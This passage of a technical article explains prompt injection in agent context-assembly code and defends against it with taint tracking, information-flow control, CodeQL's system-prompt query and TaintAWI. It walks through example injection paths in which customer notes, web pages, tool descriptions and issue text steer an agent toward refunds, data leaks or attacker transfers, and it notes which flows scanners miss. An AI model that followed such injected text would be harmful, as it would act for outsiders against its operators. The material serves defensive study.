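# Taint tracking and information-flow control for the code that builds AI agents' prompts

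## How agent prompts are built, and what taint tracking and information-flow control are

An AI agent is a program that sends text, called the prompt, to a large language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's reply, and repeats this until the task is complete. Ordinary code, here called the *context assembly code*, builds the prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's question, descriptions of the available tools, fetched documents, and notes kept from earlier sessions. Some of that material comes from outsiders, and the model may follow an instruction that appears anywhere in the prompt. In a *prompt injection* attack, an outsider supplies text as data and the model follows it as an instruction.

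Since about 2025, researchers have applied two older computer security techniques to agents. *Taint tracking*, or taint analysis, marks data from an untrusted source and follows the mark through the program to find out whether the data reaches anywhere it can do harm. Web developers have long used it to find security holes in websites. *Information-flow control* (IFC) is more general. It gives every piece of data a label and uses rules over the labels to decide what may influence what. It grew out of work on military secrecy in the 1970s.

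### The agent loop and its messages

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a user makes a request and the model replies with either a final answer or *tool calls*, structured messages that name a function and give its arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) represents the conversation as a growing list of prompts and responses, p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂ and so on. The model draws each response from a probability distribution that depends on the whole list so far, so a sentence in the second tool result can still affect the twentieth action.

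Each message has a role. The *system message* holds the developer's standing instructions, and the *user message* holds the request. *Assistant* messages are the model's own earlier replies, and *tool* messages contain the results of tool calls. Alongside the messages, the program sends a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. The descriptions are also prompt text, and the model relies on them to choose a tool.

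Roles are supposed to determine whose instructions the model follows. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) condenses several vendors' documents into tiers of authority. System and developer prompts are near the top, together with the developer's own tool specifications. The end user is in the middle. Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents and automatically stored memory have no authority, and neither do tool descriptions that arrive over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an agent connects to tools that someone else runs. The tiers are a summary, not a standard, and vendors disagree about some of them. Below, a *privileged position* means a place in the prompt whose contents the model has been trained to treat as the developer's instructions, such as the system message or a tool description.

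A language model has no mechanism that enforces roles in the way a processor can block a program from writing to memory it does not own. The provider's software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with special markers where one role ends and the next begins, and training makes the model give more weight to text behind some markers than behind others. To measure how well the model separates roles, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role markers, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When they then put a whole conversation about gardening inside user markers, the classifier still rated passages in the style of the model's private reasoning as 85 per cent reasoning and 2 per cent user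 text. This was a case study on one small open model, but the pattern held for others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

### A support assistant with five paths

The Python program below assembles prompts for a company's support assistant. The authorised user is a support clerk, who types `question`. Customers are outsiders who fill in a web form, save notes on their accounts and send emails.

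```python
BASE    = "You help our support staff. Follow company policy."
REFUND  = "This case concerns a refund. You may call issue_refund."
GENERAL = "This case is a general enquiry. Do not issue refunds."
```

def start_session(request, customer, question):
    system = BASE

    # Path 1: a parameter of the customer's web request
    system += "\nProduct: " + request.args["product"]

    # Path 2: a note the customer saved earlier
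    system += "\nCustomer's note: " + db.load_note(customer)

    # Path 3, second half: memory from an earlier session
    system += "\nBackground: " + memory.load(customer)

    # Path 4: tool descriptions from a third-party server
    tools = OWN_TOOLS + courier_server.list_tools()

    # Path 5: an email decides which block goes in
    email = mailbox.latest(customer)
    if "refund" in email:
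        system += "\n" + REFUND
    else:
        system += "\n" + GENERAL

    messages = [{"role": "system", "content": system},
                {"role": "user", "content": question}]
    return run_agent(messages, tools)

def run_agent(messages, tools):
    while True:
        reply = call_model(messages, tools)
        messages.append(reply.as_message())
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
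        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            messages.append({"role": "tool",
                             "content": run_tool(call)})

def research(url, customer):
    # Path 3, first half: page, summary, memory
    page = web.fetch(url)
    ask = [{"role": "user", "content": "Summarise:\n" + page}]
    memory.save(customer, call_model(ask, []).text)
```

An *untrusted string* is text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user can choose. Every path starts from one.

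On Path 1, a customer can send instructions instead of a product name, and the program appends them to the developer's text. Path 2 differs only in that the text is first stored in a database, perhaps for months, and a separate program may have saved it there.

On Path 3, the outsider is the author of a web page. The model summarises the page, `research` stores the summary, and the next session's system message includes it. The summary may share no phrases with the page. Vendors give stored memory no authority, but this program puts it in the message with the most authority that a developer can write to.

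In path 4, the courier company's server returns a list of tools with descriptions, and the program adds them to the list of its own tools without changing the system message. The server's operator can change a description from one day to the next.

Path 5 copies no text from the email into the prompt. Only `REFUND` or `GENERAL` can reach it, and the developer wrote both. But anyone who can send an email containing the word "refund" can make the prompt include the sentence that permits `issue_refund`. The code alone doesn't show whether this is a flaw or the intended behaviour, because that depends on what `issue_refund` itself checks.

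The loop in `run_agent` appends tool results, which may also contain a stranger's text, but it puts them under the role meant for tool results. On Paths 1 to 4, the program puts a stranger's text, or a summary of it, where the developer's text belongs.

### Why prompts have no parameterised query

Path 1 looks like a familiar mistake. In SQL injection, which has troubled websites for nearly 30 years, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command:

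```python
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'")   # unsafe
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?", [name])        # safe
```

With the first line, a visitor can type a quotation mark to end the name early and then add a command. The second line is a *parameterised query*. The database parses the command with a gap where the name goes, and only then fills the gap. The structure of the command is already fixed by that point, so no value of `name` can change it. This protects against unknown attacks as well as known ones.

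In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting a similar fix for prompts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, points out that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, and that a parameterised query enforces this difference. A language model does the same thing with everything it receives, which is to predict the next token. It has no parser that runs before the data arrives, so it has no placeholder for the data to fill afterwards. Marking text as data, training the model to prefer instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They make an attack less likely but don't remove the vulnerability, and David C thinks it may never be fixed in the way SQL injection was. He compares the model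 instead to an "inherently confusable" *confused deputy*, a component with privileges that an outsider without them can induce to act on the outsider's behalf.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's standard catalogue of software flaws, puts prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection. Its entry *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from external data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. The parent entry is command injection. In the first example, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker appends a request for a pirate poem to the second number. The fix is a pattern check that accepts only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

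That check works because a string of that shape has no room for an instruction, which isn't true of the text in most prompts. A customer's note, for example, can easily contain one, and no pattern separates honest notes from hostile ones. MITRE rates input sanitising as highly effective without distinguishing between these two kinds of text. It also says that indirect injection, where the text comes from a third-party source, may belong under a different entry number, which would put Paths 3 and 4 outside this entry's scope. For detection, MITRE recommends testing with known attacks and reviewing the design, but it does not list static analysis of the code.

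If the model cannot enforce the boundary, the surrounding program must. David C recommends deterministic safeguards on what the system can do. David C also cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. To apply this rule, a program must track whose text has reached the model.

### Taint tracking

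A taint tracker needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. *Sources* are the points where untrusted data enters the program, such as `request.args`. *Sinks* are the places where that data can do harm, such as a database command in a web application or a privileged position in an agent's prompt. *Sanitizers* are checks or changes that make data safe, such as MITRE's pattern check. The tracker puts a mark, called the taint, on data from a source, copies the mark to whatever the program computes from that data, removes it at a sanitizer, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sink. Other fields use different terms for the same things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a retrieved passage is "context" to people who build search systems and a "taint source" to people who defend them.

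*Static* taint tracking reads the code without running it. An analyser such as GitHub's widely used CodeQL builds a graph of which expressions feed which others and searches it for a route from a source to a sink. This covers branches that no test has exercised. The analyser usually does not read the code of every library the program uses, so it relies on *library models*, short summaries of how data passes through a function. *Dynamic* taint tracking marks values while the program runs. It can stop a particular request before the prompt goes out, but it slows the program down and covers only the runs that take place.

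| Path | Source | Sink | What a tracker must follow in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | web request parameter | system message | one joining of strings |
| 2 | customer's saved note | system message | a database, which other code may have filled |
| 3 | fetched web page | next session's system message | a model call, then stored memory |
| 4 | third-party server | tool list | a network reply |
| 5 | email text | system message | a branch, with no copied text |

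Both kinds of tracker produce *false positives*, which are alarms about harmless flows, and *false negatives*, which are harmful flows that raise no alarm. If the developer's code rejects any `product` that is not in the company's catalogue, Path 1 is harmless, but a tracker that does not list this check as a sanitizer still reports it. Path 2 is a false negative if the list of sources leaves out database reads. Adding all database reads to the list would catch it, but would also flag the opening hours that the company's own staff typed in.

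Path 3 forces a harder choice because a tracker has to treat the *model call*, the point at which the program sends a prompt and receives the output, as a function with unknown internals. If the output does not inherit the input's taint, the tracker misses Path 3. If it does, every reply to a prompt that contains a stranger's text is tainted, even a bare "yes". Plain taint tracking cannot detect Path 5, because it follows copies and computations, and Path 5 involves neither.

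### Denning's lattice and the influence of branches

The theory behind labels is fifty years old and does cover Path 5. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a system by its storage objects (files or variables), its processes, a finite set of security classes, an operator ⊕ and a relation →. The operator gives the class of a result computed from two operands. A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. A program that stores a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ in b is secure only if

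class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that the classes then form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two elements have a least upper bound, and that ⊕ yields this bound, the *join*. For the policy to be consistent, → must be transitive, because allowing b := a followed by c := b in effect allows c := a. Each operand must also be allowed to flow into the class of the result, because otherwise someone could compute a + b with b set to zero and get a copy of a under a less restrictive label. If a and b may both flow to a place, they can be combined there, so the combination may as well be allowed to flow there too.

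For the support assistant two classes are enough, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T → U allowed and U → T forbidden. The joins are

T ⊕ T = T,  T ⊕ U = U,  U ⊕ U = U.

On Path 1, the constant `BASE` has class T and the request parameter has class U, so the joined string has class T ⊕ U = U. The system message must have class T, so the flow would need U → T, which the rule rejects. These trust classes describe *integrity*. The same mathematics handles *confidentiality*, which Denning's own examples address, and a label can record both. Garby and colleagues use labels that are sets containing U (untrusted), S (secret), both or neither, and join them by union. A prompt that contains both a stranger's email and a customer's bank balance therefore has the label {U, S}.

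When the join is applied to `run_agent`, a conversation's label is the join of the labels of all its messages, so one untrusted tool result makes the whole conversation untrusted, along with every later reply and tool call. This is correct, because any of those replies and calls might depend on the injected text. But it also means that once the agent has read its first email, it can't do anything that requires trust.

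Denning also distinguished *explicit flows*, which transfer data as assignment does, from *implicit flows*, which pass information through a decision. For example, if b is not zero before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", its value afterwards reveals whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A branch is therefore secure only if the condition's class is allowed to flow to every variable that any of the alternatives assigns. On Path 5, the condition has class U and both alternatives assign to `system`, which must have class T. The rule rejects the program even though it copies no text from the condition into `system`.

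Enforcing this while a program runs is harder than it looks. A machine designed by J. S. Fenton, which Denning discusses, gives a class to the program's current position as well. On entering a branch it joins the class of the condition to that of the position, and every assignment inside the branch picks up the result. If variables keep fixed classes, this suffices. If their classes change with their contents, Fenton's own counterexample defeats it:

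```python
b = c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

Suppose a is untrusted and everything else starts as trusted. If a is true, the first branch does not run, and c stays false and trusted. The second branch then runs under a trusted condition, so b becomes true and trusted. If a is false, c becomes true and untrusted, the second branch does not run, and b stays false and trusted. In both cases b ends up equal to a but labeled trusted, because skipping the assignment to c reveals that a is true without marking c as untrusted. Path 5 as written avoids this problem because one of its two assignments always runs and marks `system` as untrusted. Without the `else` block, an email that lacks the word "refund" would leave `system` labeled trusted.

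One repair has the compiler work out which variables a branch could change and insert instructions that raise their labels whether or not the branch runs. Denning preferred to check the whole program before it runs. This check adds no running time, and it also stops a program from deliberately triggering security violations so that the log of refusals reveals a secret. But it covers only flows that the program text specifies, so a language defect such as unchecked array bounds can still let information leak.

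### Security types and noninterference

Denning had argued informally that such a check is correct. The proof came twenty years later from Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*. They turned the lattice conditions into a type system, the same kind of device by which a compiler refuses to add a number to a word. Each value has a security class τ as its type. A variable that holds such values has type τ *var*. A command has type τ *cmd* if every assignment inside it goes to a variable of class τ or higher. In the order they use, T is below U. Leaving out the bookkeeping for variable names, the rules for assignment and branching are these, with conditions above the line and conclusion below:

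```
e : τ var      e' : τ
---------------------
   e := e' : τ cmd


e : τ      c : τ cmd      c' : τ cmd
------------------------------------
    if e then c else c' : τ cmd
```

Two conversions make the rules more flexible. A value may move up from T to U, since it is safe to treat trusted text as untrusted. A command may move down from U *cmd* to T *cmd*, because a command that assigns only to untrusted variables also meets the weaker condition for T *cmd*.

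On Path 5 the variable `system` has type T *var*, so both assignments to it have type T *cmd*. The condition has type U because it depends on the email. The branching rule requires the condition and both assignments to have the same class τ. The condition's type cannot be lowered to T and the assignments' type cannot be raised to U, so the program has no type and the compiler rejects it. Path 1 fails at the assignment rule because `system` requires a value of class T and the joined string has class U.

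A program that passes satisfies *noninterference*. If two runs start with the same values in every trusted variable and both finish, the trusted variables also end with the same values, however the untrusted variables differed at the start. This is much stronger than a clean result from a bug finder because it covers every input. *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) later confirmed the result for secrecy with a computer-checked proof, for a language with loops and branches but no threads.

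Randomness is one of two features of agents that the original theorem doesn't cover. Volpano and colleagues note that adding a random number generator makes the theorem fail, because two runs from the same state can then end differently. A model call that samples its output has the same effect, so a theorem about agents has to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead.

The other is *endorsement*, a deliberate step that raises data from untrusted to trusted. Full noninterference would forbid a support assistant from letting any action depend on a customer's email, but acting on those emails is most of its job, so the developer needs an exception. For Path 1, the code might check the name against the product catalogue and then declare it trusted. For Path 5, the developer might declare that the email may decide this one yes-or-no question. An earlier proposal by Jens Palsberg and Peter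 Ørbæk included such an operator, called `trust`. Volpano and colleagues accepted that it was useful but left it out because their theorem no longer held with it, and they found it hard to characterise what the analysis would still guarantee. Part of the difficulty is that an endorsement is only as good as the developer's reason for it. The dual-LLM pattern confines untrusted text to a second model without tools, but the developer faces the same question of whether to trust the data when that model returns its answer.

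### AgentDojo

Several agent defences built on these ideas report scores on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, and gives the agent some 70 tools for reading and changing their data. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, and the benchmark plants the text for it where an outsider could write, for instance in an email. The first version paired 97 user tasks with injection tasks to make 629 cases; version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used, has 949. Fixed functions inspect the simulated world after each run and produce three scores: the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack (*benign utility*), the share of attacked cases in which it completes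 them with no adversarial side effects (*utility under attack*), and the share in which the attacker's goal comes about (*attack success rate*). A low attack success rate may not be due to the defence. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against two current models, even without a defence, over 20 banking cases per condition. Fixed attacks also make defences look stronger than they are. One filter that stopped all of them on the model GPT-4o-mini let 28 per cent through once Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite the injections. An audit in *The Same Zero* (2026) also found 11 attacks at the level of tool calls that the benchmark's success checks had missed. The injected text arrives in tool results and never in the system message or a tool description, so an AgentDojo score does not measure whether context assembly code lets a stranger's text into a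 privileged position.

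## GitHub's CodeQL query for untrusted text in system prompts

On 8 July 2026, GitHub released `js/system-prompt-injection`, a static taint-tracking check for JavaScript and TypeScript. It looks for flows like Path 1, where a web visitor's text ends up in the system message. The check is one of 497 security queries in the default set, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026). Projects that use code scanning on github.com got it automatically, as they do every new version of CodeQL (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*).

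### How CodeQL searches a program

CodeQL compiles a program into a relational database of its functions, calls, variables and so on, and each security check is a query over that database. All the taint queries share one data-flow engine, which *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) describes. The engine follows a value through assignments, function parameters, return values and object properties, and through operations that make a new value from it, such as joining two strings. *Local* flow stays inside one function, while *global* flow crosses calls and returns. Security queries need global flow, although it is less precise, because the code that receives a request is often far from the code that does something dangerous with it.

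Each query then declares its sources, sinks and barriers. For system prompts the declarations amount to this:

```
source    text that a user of the web application supplied
sink      a system prompt or a tool description
barrier   a check that limits the text to fixed values
```

CodeQL calls a sanitizer a *barrier*. Some barriers always stop tracking. Others, called guards, are tests that stop it only on the branch where the test succeeds.

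The engine relies on library models for calls into the language runtime, the standard library and third-party packages. A call without a model passes on no taint. Cao and colleagues say CodeQL deliberately misses some real flows in exchange for speed and fewer false alarms. Sources and sinks also depend on models. Someone at GitHub has to specify that `req.query` in the web framework Express holds a visitor's text, and that the `system` field in Anthropic's library holds a prompt.

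### Which parts of a prompt are sinks

The developer BazookaMusic proposed the query in June 2026 in pull request 21953, a proposed code change and its discussion, in CodeQL's public repository. BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, lists seven packages whose calls the query recognises. Most are SDKs, libraries that programs use to call a provider's models.

| Package | What counts as a system-prompt sink |
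|---|---|
| OpenAI | message text under a privileged role |
| OpenAI Agents | an agent's instructions; descriptions of tools and of handoffs to other agents |
| OpenAI Guardrails | the same as OpenAI Agents |
| Anthropic | the `system` field |
| Google GenAI | the system instruction |
| LangChain | a chat model's system message |
| OpenRouter | a chat request's system message |

Anthropic's SDK gives the system prompt its own field, so one line in CodeQL's model tables can mark it as a sink. OpenAI's SDK puts all messages in one array, and whether a message's text is a sink depends on the `role` field next to it. Those tables cannot express that condition, so BazookaMusic wrote it in CodeQL's query language. The first version filtered on the roles system, developer, assistant and model. The advice in GitHub's published help page, *System prompt injection*, mentions only system-level and developer-level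 prompts and tool descriptions.

Tool descriptions are on the list because the developer is supposed to control them. GitHub's example is a research assistant that pastes a visitor's `topic` into the description of its lookup tool, which lets the visitor write instructions in a place meant for the developer's. But BazookaMusic's list includes tool descriptions only for OpenAI's Agents and Guardrails packages. For Anthropic's SDK, it includes only the `system` field, so a tool description sent directly through that SDK probably raises no alert.

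A change in CodeQL 2.26.0 shows how much the query depends on roles. GitHub reclassified the prompt of OpenAI's old completions endpoint from a system-prompt sink to a user-prompt sink, because the endpoint takes a single free-form prompt with no role separation. The new classification is accurate, but it means the default scan does not report untrusted text in that prompt, even though the text sits in the same string as the developer's instructions with no role marker between them.

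### From the request to the alert

GitHub's main example is a chat page whose visitors can choose a persona for the assistant. In condensed form:

```javascript
const persona = req.query.persona;
await client.chat.completions.create({
  model: MODEL,
  messages: [
    { role: "system", content: "Act as a " + persona },
    { role: "user", content: req.query.message }
  ]
});
```

A visitor requests the page with a `persona` parameter in the address. CodeQL's model of Express marks `req.query` as a source, so the value read from it is tainted. The engine follows the taint through the assignment to the variable `persona` and then through the string join, whose result becomes the `content` of an object. The query finds that the object's `role` is "system" and that the array containing it goes to a chat call on an OpenAI client. It raises an alert with the message that this system prompt depends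 on a user-provided value, and links to where the value came in. `req.query.message` is also tainted and goes into the same call, but it causes no alert because its role is "user".

An alert shows a source, a sink, and by default up to four sample routes between them. Blocking those routes may therefore leave others open.

One of GitHub's two suggested fixes is an allowlist. The developer lists the permitted personas (pirate, teacher and poet in the example), and the program rejects any request that names another. The check is a guard, so the engine drops the taint on the branch where `persona` matches one of the developer's strings. BazookaMusic first added barriers of this kind to the prompt queries, then deleted them because CodeQL's taint library already treats comparison with a constant as a barrier.

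This fix prevents visitors from adding their own text to the system message, but it leaves an implicit flow. The visitor still determines which of three system messages the model receives, just as the email on Path 5 determines the choice between `REFUND` and `GENERAL`. In information-flow control terms, the allowlist is an endorsement, and the developer vouches for each entry on it. CodeQL checks that the comparison exists but doesn't evaluate the entries, so it would not raise an alert if someone later added "manager who may approve any refund" to the list.

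### Moving the text into a user message

The other fix keeps the visitor's free text but sends it in a message with the user role. The system message then instructs the model to adopt the persona the user provides, but not to follow any other instructions in it.

The alert disappears because a user message is not a sink for this query. The model still reads the same text, but with a different role marker in front of it, and Ye and colleagues found that models respond to these markers imperfectly. In its help for the companion query on user prompts, GitHub warns that unsanitised data in a user-role template can still override instructions, extract sensitive context or trigger tool calls. The sentence added to the system message is a request to the model, and the program cannot enforce it. MITRE proposes a similar sentence in one of its examples of prompt injection, but cautions that developers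 cannot confirm they have eliminated the dangerous behaviour without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

The repair is still reasonable on the persona page. The visitor who supplies the persona also writes the chat message, so moving the persona gives them no additional influence.

The support assistant is different, because two people are involved. Here is the same repair for Path 1:

```python
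messages = [
    {"role": "system", "content": BASE},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Product: " + request.args["product"]},
    {"role": "user", "content": question}]
```

The customer chose `product` and the clerk typed `question`, but the model now receives both as the user's words. If a customer writes a refund request into the product field, it carries the clerk's authority. In the tiers that Damianakis and Psounis compiled, the user ranks above retrieved documents and tool results, which have no authority. A customer's form entry belongs in that lowest tier, so the repair should move `product` down two tiers but moves it only one. The default scan doesn't report the remaining problem.

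### One query on by default, the other off

BazookaMusic split the problem between two queries. The system-prompt query is rated "high" for precision and 7.8 out of 10 for security severity, and it is in the default suite. The user-prompt query looks for the same sources in user-role messages. It is excluded from all the standard suites because its precision is rated "low", so developers have to run it deliberately.

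The rating is low because developers normally want user messages to contain text from users. BazookaMusic presents the query mainly as a way to see every flow into a prompt, including flows that are not obvious from the code. The two queries also differ in how they treat *guardrails*, which are filters that check a prompt for attacks before it reaches the model. The user-prompt query accepts OpenAI's guarded client as a barrier, even though a developer may have misconfigured it. The system-prompt query does not, on the grounds that a guardrail is non-deterministic and that user input should not be in a system prompt at all.

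A trial of the Python versions gives an idea of what the default setting leaves out. In *Prompt injection detection for python*, BazookaMusic (2026) ran both queries on open-source applications that use model SDKs. The system-prompt query raised 3 alerts and the user-prompt query raised 83. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, read the source code behind each alert and judged 84 of the 86 correct. One was wrong because CodeQL had confused two classes with the same name. The other followed a real flow, but CodeQL had not recognised its safety check.

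Of the low-precision query's 83 alerts, 82 were correct in these results. An alert counted as correct if untrusted text really reached the kind of prompt it named, even if the application was meant to work that way. Seventeen of the alerts concern one research tool, and all of them trace the research question that a logged-in user submits, which the tool needs in its prompts to be useful. The figure of 82 out of 83 measures how well CodeQL follows data, whereas the "low" precision label describes how often a developer would want to act on an alert.

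Some of the 83 deserve action. In PostHog, a product analytics platform, the query found two flows that begin with a report on a recorded user interview. An outside service sends the transcript and summary of the call, PostHog stores them, and later code joins the summaries into a user message. An interviewee could therefore get an instruction to a model by saying it during the call. This is the kind of indirect prompt injection that most worries people who build agents, and a default scan would not report it because the text arrives in a user message.

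Three alerts are too few to establish a rate for the system-prompt query. Two came from NewsBlur, a news reader, which inserts a submitted classification prompt into Anthropic's system prompt after checking only that it is no longer than 500 characters. The third, from an application called blog2video, was the one with the unrecognised check. The application puts a layout's identifier into its system prompt, but first tests it against a pattern of lower-case letters, digits and underscores, or against a list of known layouts. Opus counted this as a real flow with a concern attached. BazookaMusic called it a false positive, and decided against adding a barrier for that validation library because other libraries do the same job in other ways. The trial examined only the alerts the queries raised, so it did not measure how many flows both queries missed.

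CodeQL did not yet have this pair of queries for Python in early September 2026. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1* (2026) introduced one experimental query, `py/prompt-injection`, in February. Pull request 22008, which BazookaMusic opened on 18 June, would replace it with the same pair as in JavaScript, again with only the system-prompt query on by default. The request was still open in mid-July. GitHub listed no new Python prompt query in *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026), *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026), or its September summary of version 2.26.4.

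### Where the taint starts

A query can report only flows from sources that are enabled for the scan. CodeQL sorts sources into groups, some of which are called *threat models*. Data in an incoming web request is a *remote* source, and every unsafe example in GitHub's help for the system-prompt query starts from a remote source.

CodeQL puts other inputs that matter to an agent in different groups. GitHub's release notes describe database reads in Go as *local* sources. In JavaScript, a reply to a request that the program sent, such as a fetched web page, belongs to a separate *response* threat model, which GitHub (2026) extended in CodeQL 2.26.3. GitHub describes the system-prompt query's sources as user-provided values, so a default scan most likely does not treat database reads or fetched pages as tainted. The same applies to tool results, which are only as tainted as whatever the tool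 read. GitHub's description does not cover model outputs either.

The support assistant is a Python program, so the released query cannot read it at all. For a JavaScript translation that calls one of the listed SDKs, the default results should be these:

| Path | Reported? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1: request parameter | yes | a remote source, one string join and a system message |
| 2: saved note | usually not | the database read is probably not an active source |
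| 4: third-party tool list | no | the server's reply is probably not an active source, and only some SDKs have tool descriptions as sinks |
| 5: email decides a branch | no | no text passes from the email to the prompt |

The PostHog case is an exception to path 2. There, the Python version of the query followed data from the incoming report into the database and out again. It could do this because the code that saves the record and the code that loads it are in the same repository, and both use an object-relational mapper, a library that presents database rows as ordinary objects. If a separate program saves the customer's notes, CodeQL can't trace them back to the request they came in with, and it treats the read like any other.

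GitHub's tool example may make the query seem to cover more of Path 4 than it does. The example has the right sink, but in it a web visitor's text reaches a description that the developer's own code builds. On Path 4, the whole description comes from the courier company's server. A team could switch on the response and local groups and write its own sink models, but it would then have to sort through alerts about every page and record that the program reads.

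For Path 5, more sources would not help. Path 3 passes through a model call, which tools such as TaintP2X try to follow.

The remote group also does not distinguish an outsider from the authorised user. If the clerk's `question` came in through a web form, it would have the same taint as the customer's `product`. The NewsBlur alerts may be an example of this, if the person who writes the classification prompt is the reader whose news it classifies. CodeQL can establish that the text came from outside the program, but someone who knows the application has to judge whose text it is and whom it could harm.

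### Missing library models

When CodeQL misses a flow between a listed source and a listed sink, the usual reason is a library call. The engine rarely loses taint in plain code. Each library model matches a particular function, call shape and argument position, so a call that doesn't fit the pattern gets no model. A model can also be incomplete, passing taint to one part of a result but not to another.

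Code that assembles context makes many small library calls to add to lists and join strings. CodeQL already tracked taint through Python's `list.append`, and version 2.26.4 added `list.extend` and `list.insert` (GitHub, 2026). Until that September release, CodeQL could lose the taint on a message that a Python program added to its list with `extend`.

The query misses every flow that ends in a sink it doesn't recognise. While preparing the Python queries, BazookaMusic compared the models with the SDKs' source code and found that the OpenRouter model described a function that the official Python SDK doesn't use for chat. The test files contained the same wrong call, so they couldn't have exposed the mistake. The query also finds no sink in a program that skips the SDKs and posts its messages straight to a provider's web address. It can't check prompts in GitHub Actions workflow files either,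 because these are configuration files and contain no JavaScript calls to an SDK.

Sources need the same upkeep. GitHub did not treat the declared inputs of one type of controller in the web framework Sails as remote sources until CodeQL 2.26.3, in August 2026. The July version of the scan could have missed a Sails application that put such an input into a system prompt. Barriers can also be wrong, which hides real flows. Also in August, GitHub stopped treating some C#, Go and Java functions as full sanitizers in its queries on file paths and web redirects.

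Cao and colleagues tested other CodeQL queries, mostly for file-path and command-injection flaws, on 172 real flows. The queries stopped reporting 26.2 per cent of these flows after the code was rewritten in ordinary-looking ways that kept the vulnerability.

GitHub now also sells an AI scanner alongside CodeQL. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (October 2026) introduces an agent that explores a repository within a fixed time budget and concentrates on the code most likely to be vulnerable. GitHub says the agent finds issues that rule-based analysis can miss, and it skips whatever CodeQL has already reported. A separate setting, AI applications scanning, looks for risks that include indirect prompt injection, according to GitHub's documentation. That setting could cover flows like Paths 2 and 4. The October announcement gives no detection rates, however, and a CodeQL query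 applies the same written rule to every flow it can see, which a time-limited search by a model cannot do.

Amazon had a Python rule for prompt injection nine months before GitHub had its JavaScript query. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) describes the rule as detecting attacks through crafted user inputs. It also lists a rule that flags programs that process or display a model's output without validating it. GitHub's prompt queries stop at the model call and have no counterpart to this second rule.

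## TaintAWI: finding untrusted text in the prompts of GitHub Actions workflows

Many software projects start agents from GitHub Actions workflow files, which CodeQL's system-prompt query cannot check. TaintAWI is a static taint tracker that reads these files. Wang, Hou and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, and named the flaw it looks for *agentic workflow injection* (AWI). A workflow has this flaw if an outsider's text can enter the prompt of an agent that runs with the project's permissions, and can then influence what the agent does or what a later script does with the agent's answer.

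### How a workflow file builds a prompt

GitHub Actions is GitHub's automation service. A project's maintainers put *workflow* files in its repository, and GitHub runs a workflow whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an *issue* (a bug report or a request) or a *pull request* (a proposed code change). A workflow has one or more *jobs*, each a series of *steps* that run on a temporary machine. A step either contains shell commands or calls an *action*, a reusable component that often comes from another project. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish actions that start a coding agent. GitHub's own `ai-inference` action only sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply.

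Maintainers use these actions to sort, summarise and answer issues that strangers file. The workflow below, condensed from one in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, chooses labels for each new issue.

```yaml
on:
  issues: { types: [opened] }
jobs:
  get-labels:
    outputs:
      labels: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
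        with:
          allow-users: "*"
          prompt: |
            Pick labels for the issue below.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
            Answer in JSON.
  apply-labels:
    needs: get-labels
    steps:
      - env:
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABELS: ${{ needs.get-labels.outputs.labels }}
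        run: |
          for label in $(echo "$LABELS" | jq -r '.labels[]'); do
            gh issue edit "$NUMBER" --add-label "$label"
          done
```

GitHub replaces each expression in `${{ }}` with its value before the step runs, so the issue's title and body end up in the prompt between two sentences a maintainer wrote. This is Path 1 again, with the workflow file as the context assembly code. The second job extracts the label names from the agent's answer and attaches them to the issue with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool.

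Some maintainers copy the issue text into an environment variable before using it. This protects a shell script, much as a parameterised query protects a database, but it doesn't protect a prompt, because the model receives the same text either way.

### PromptPwnd, Clinejection and the Claude Code action

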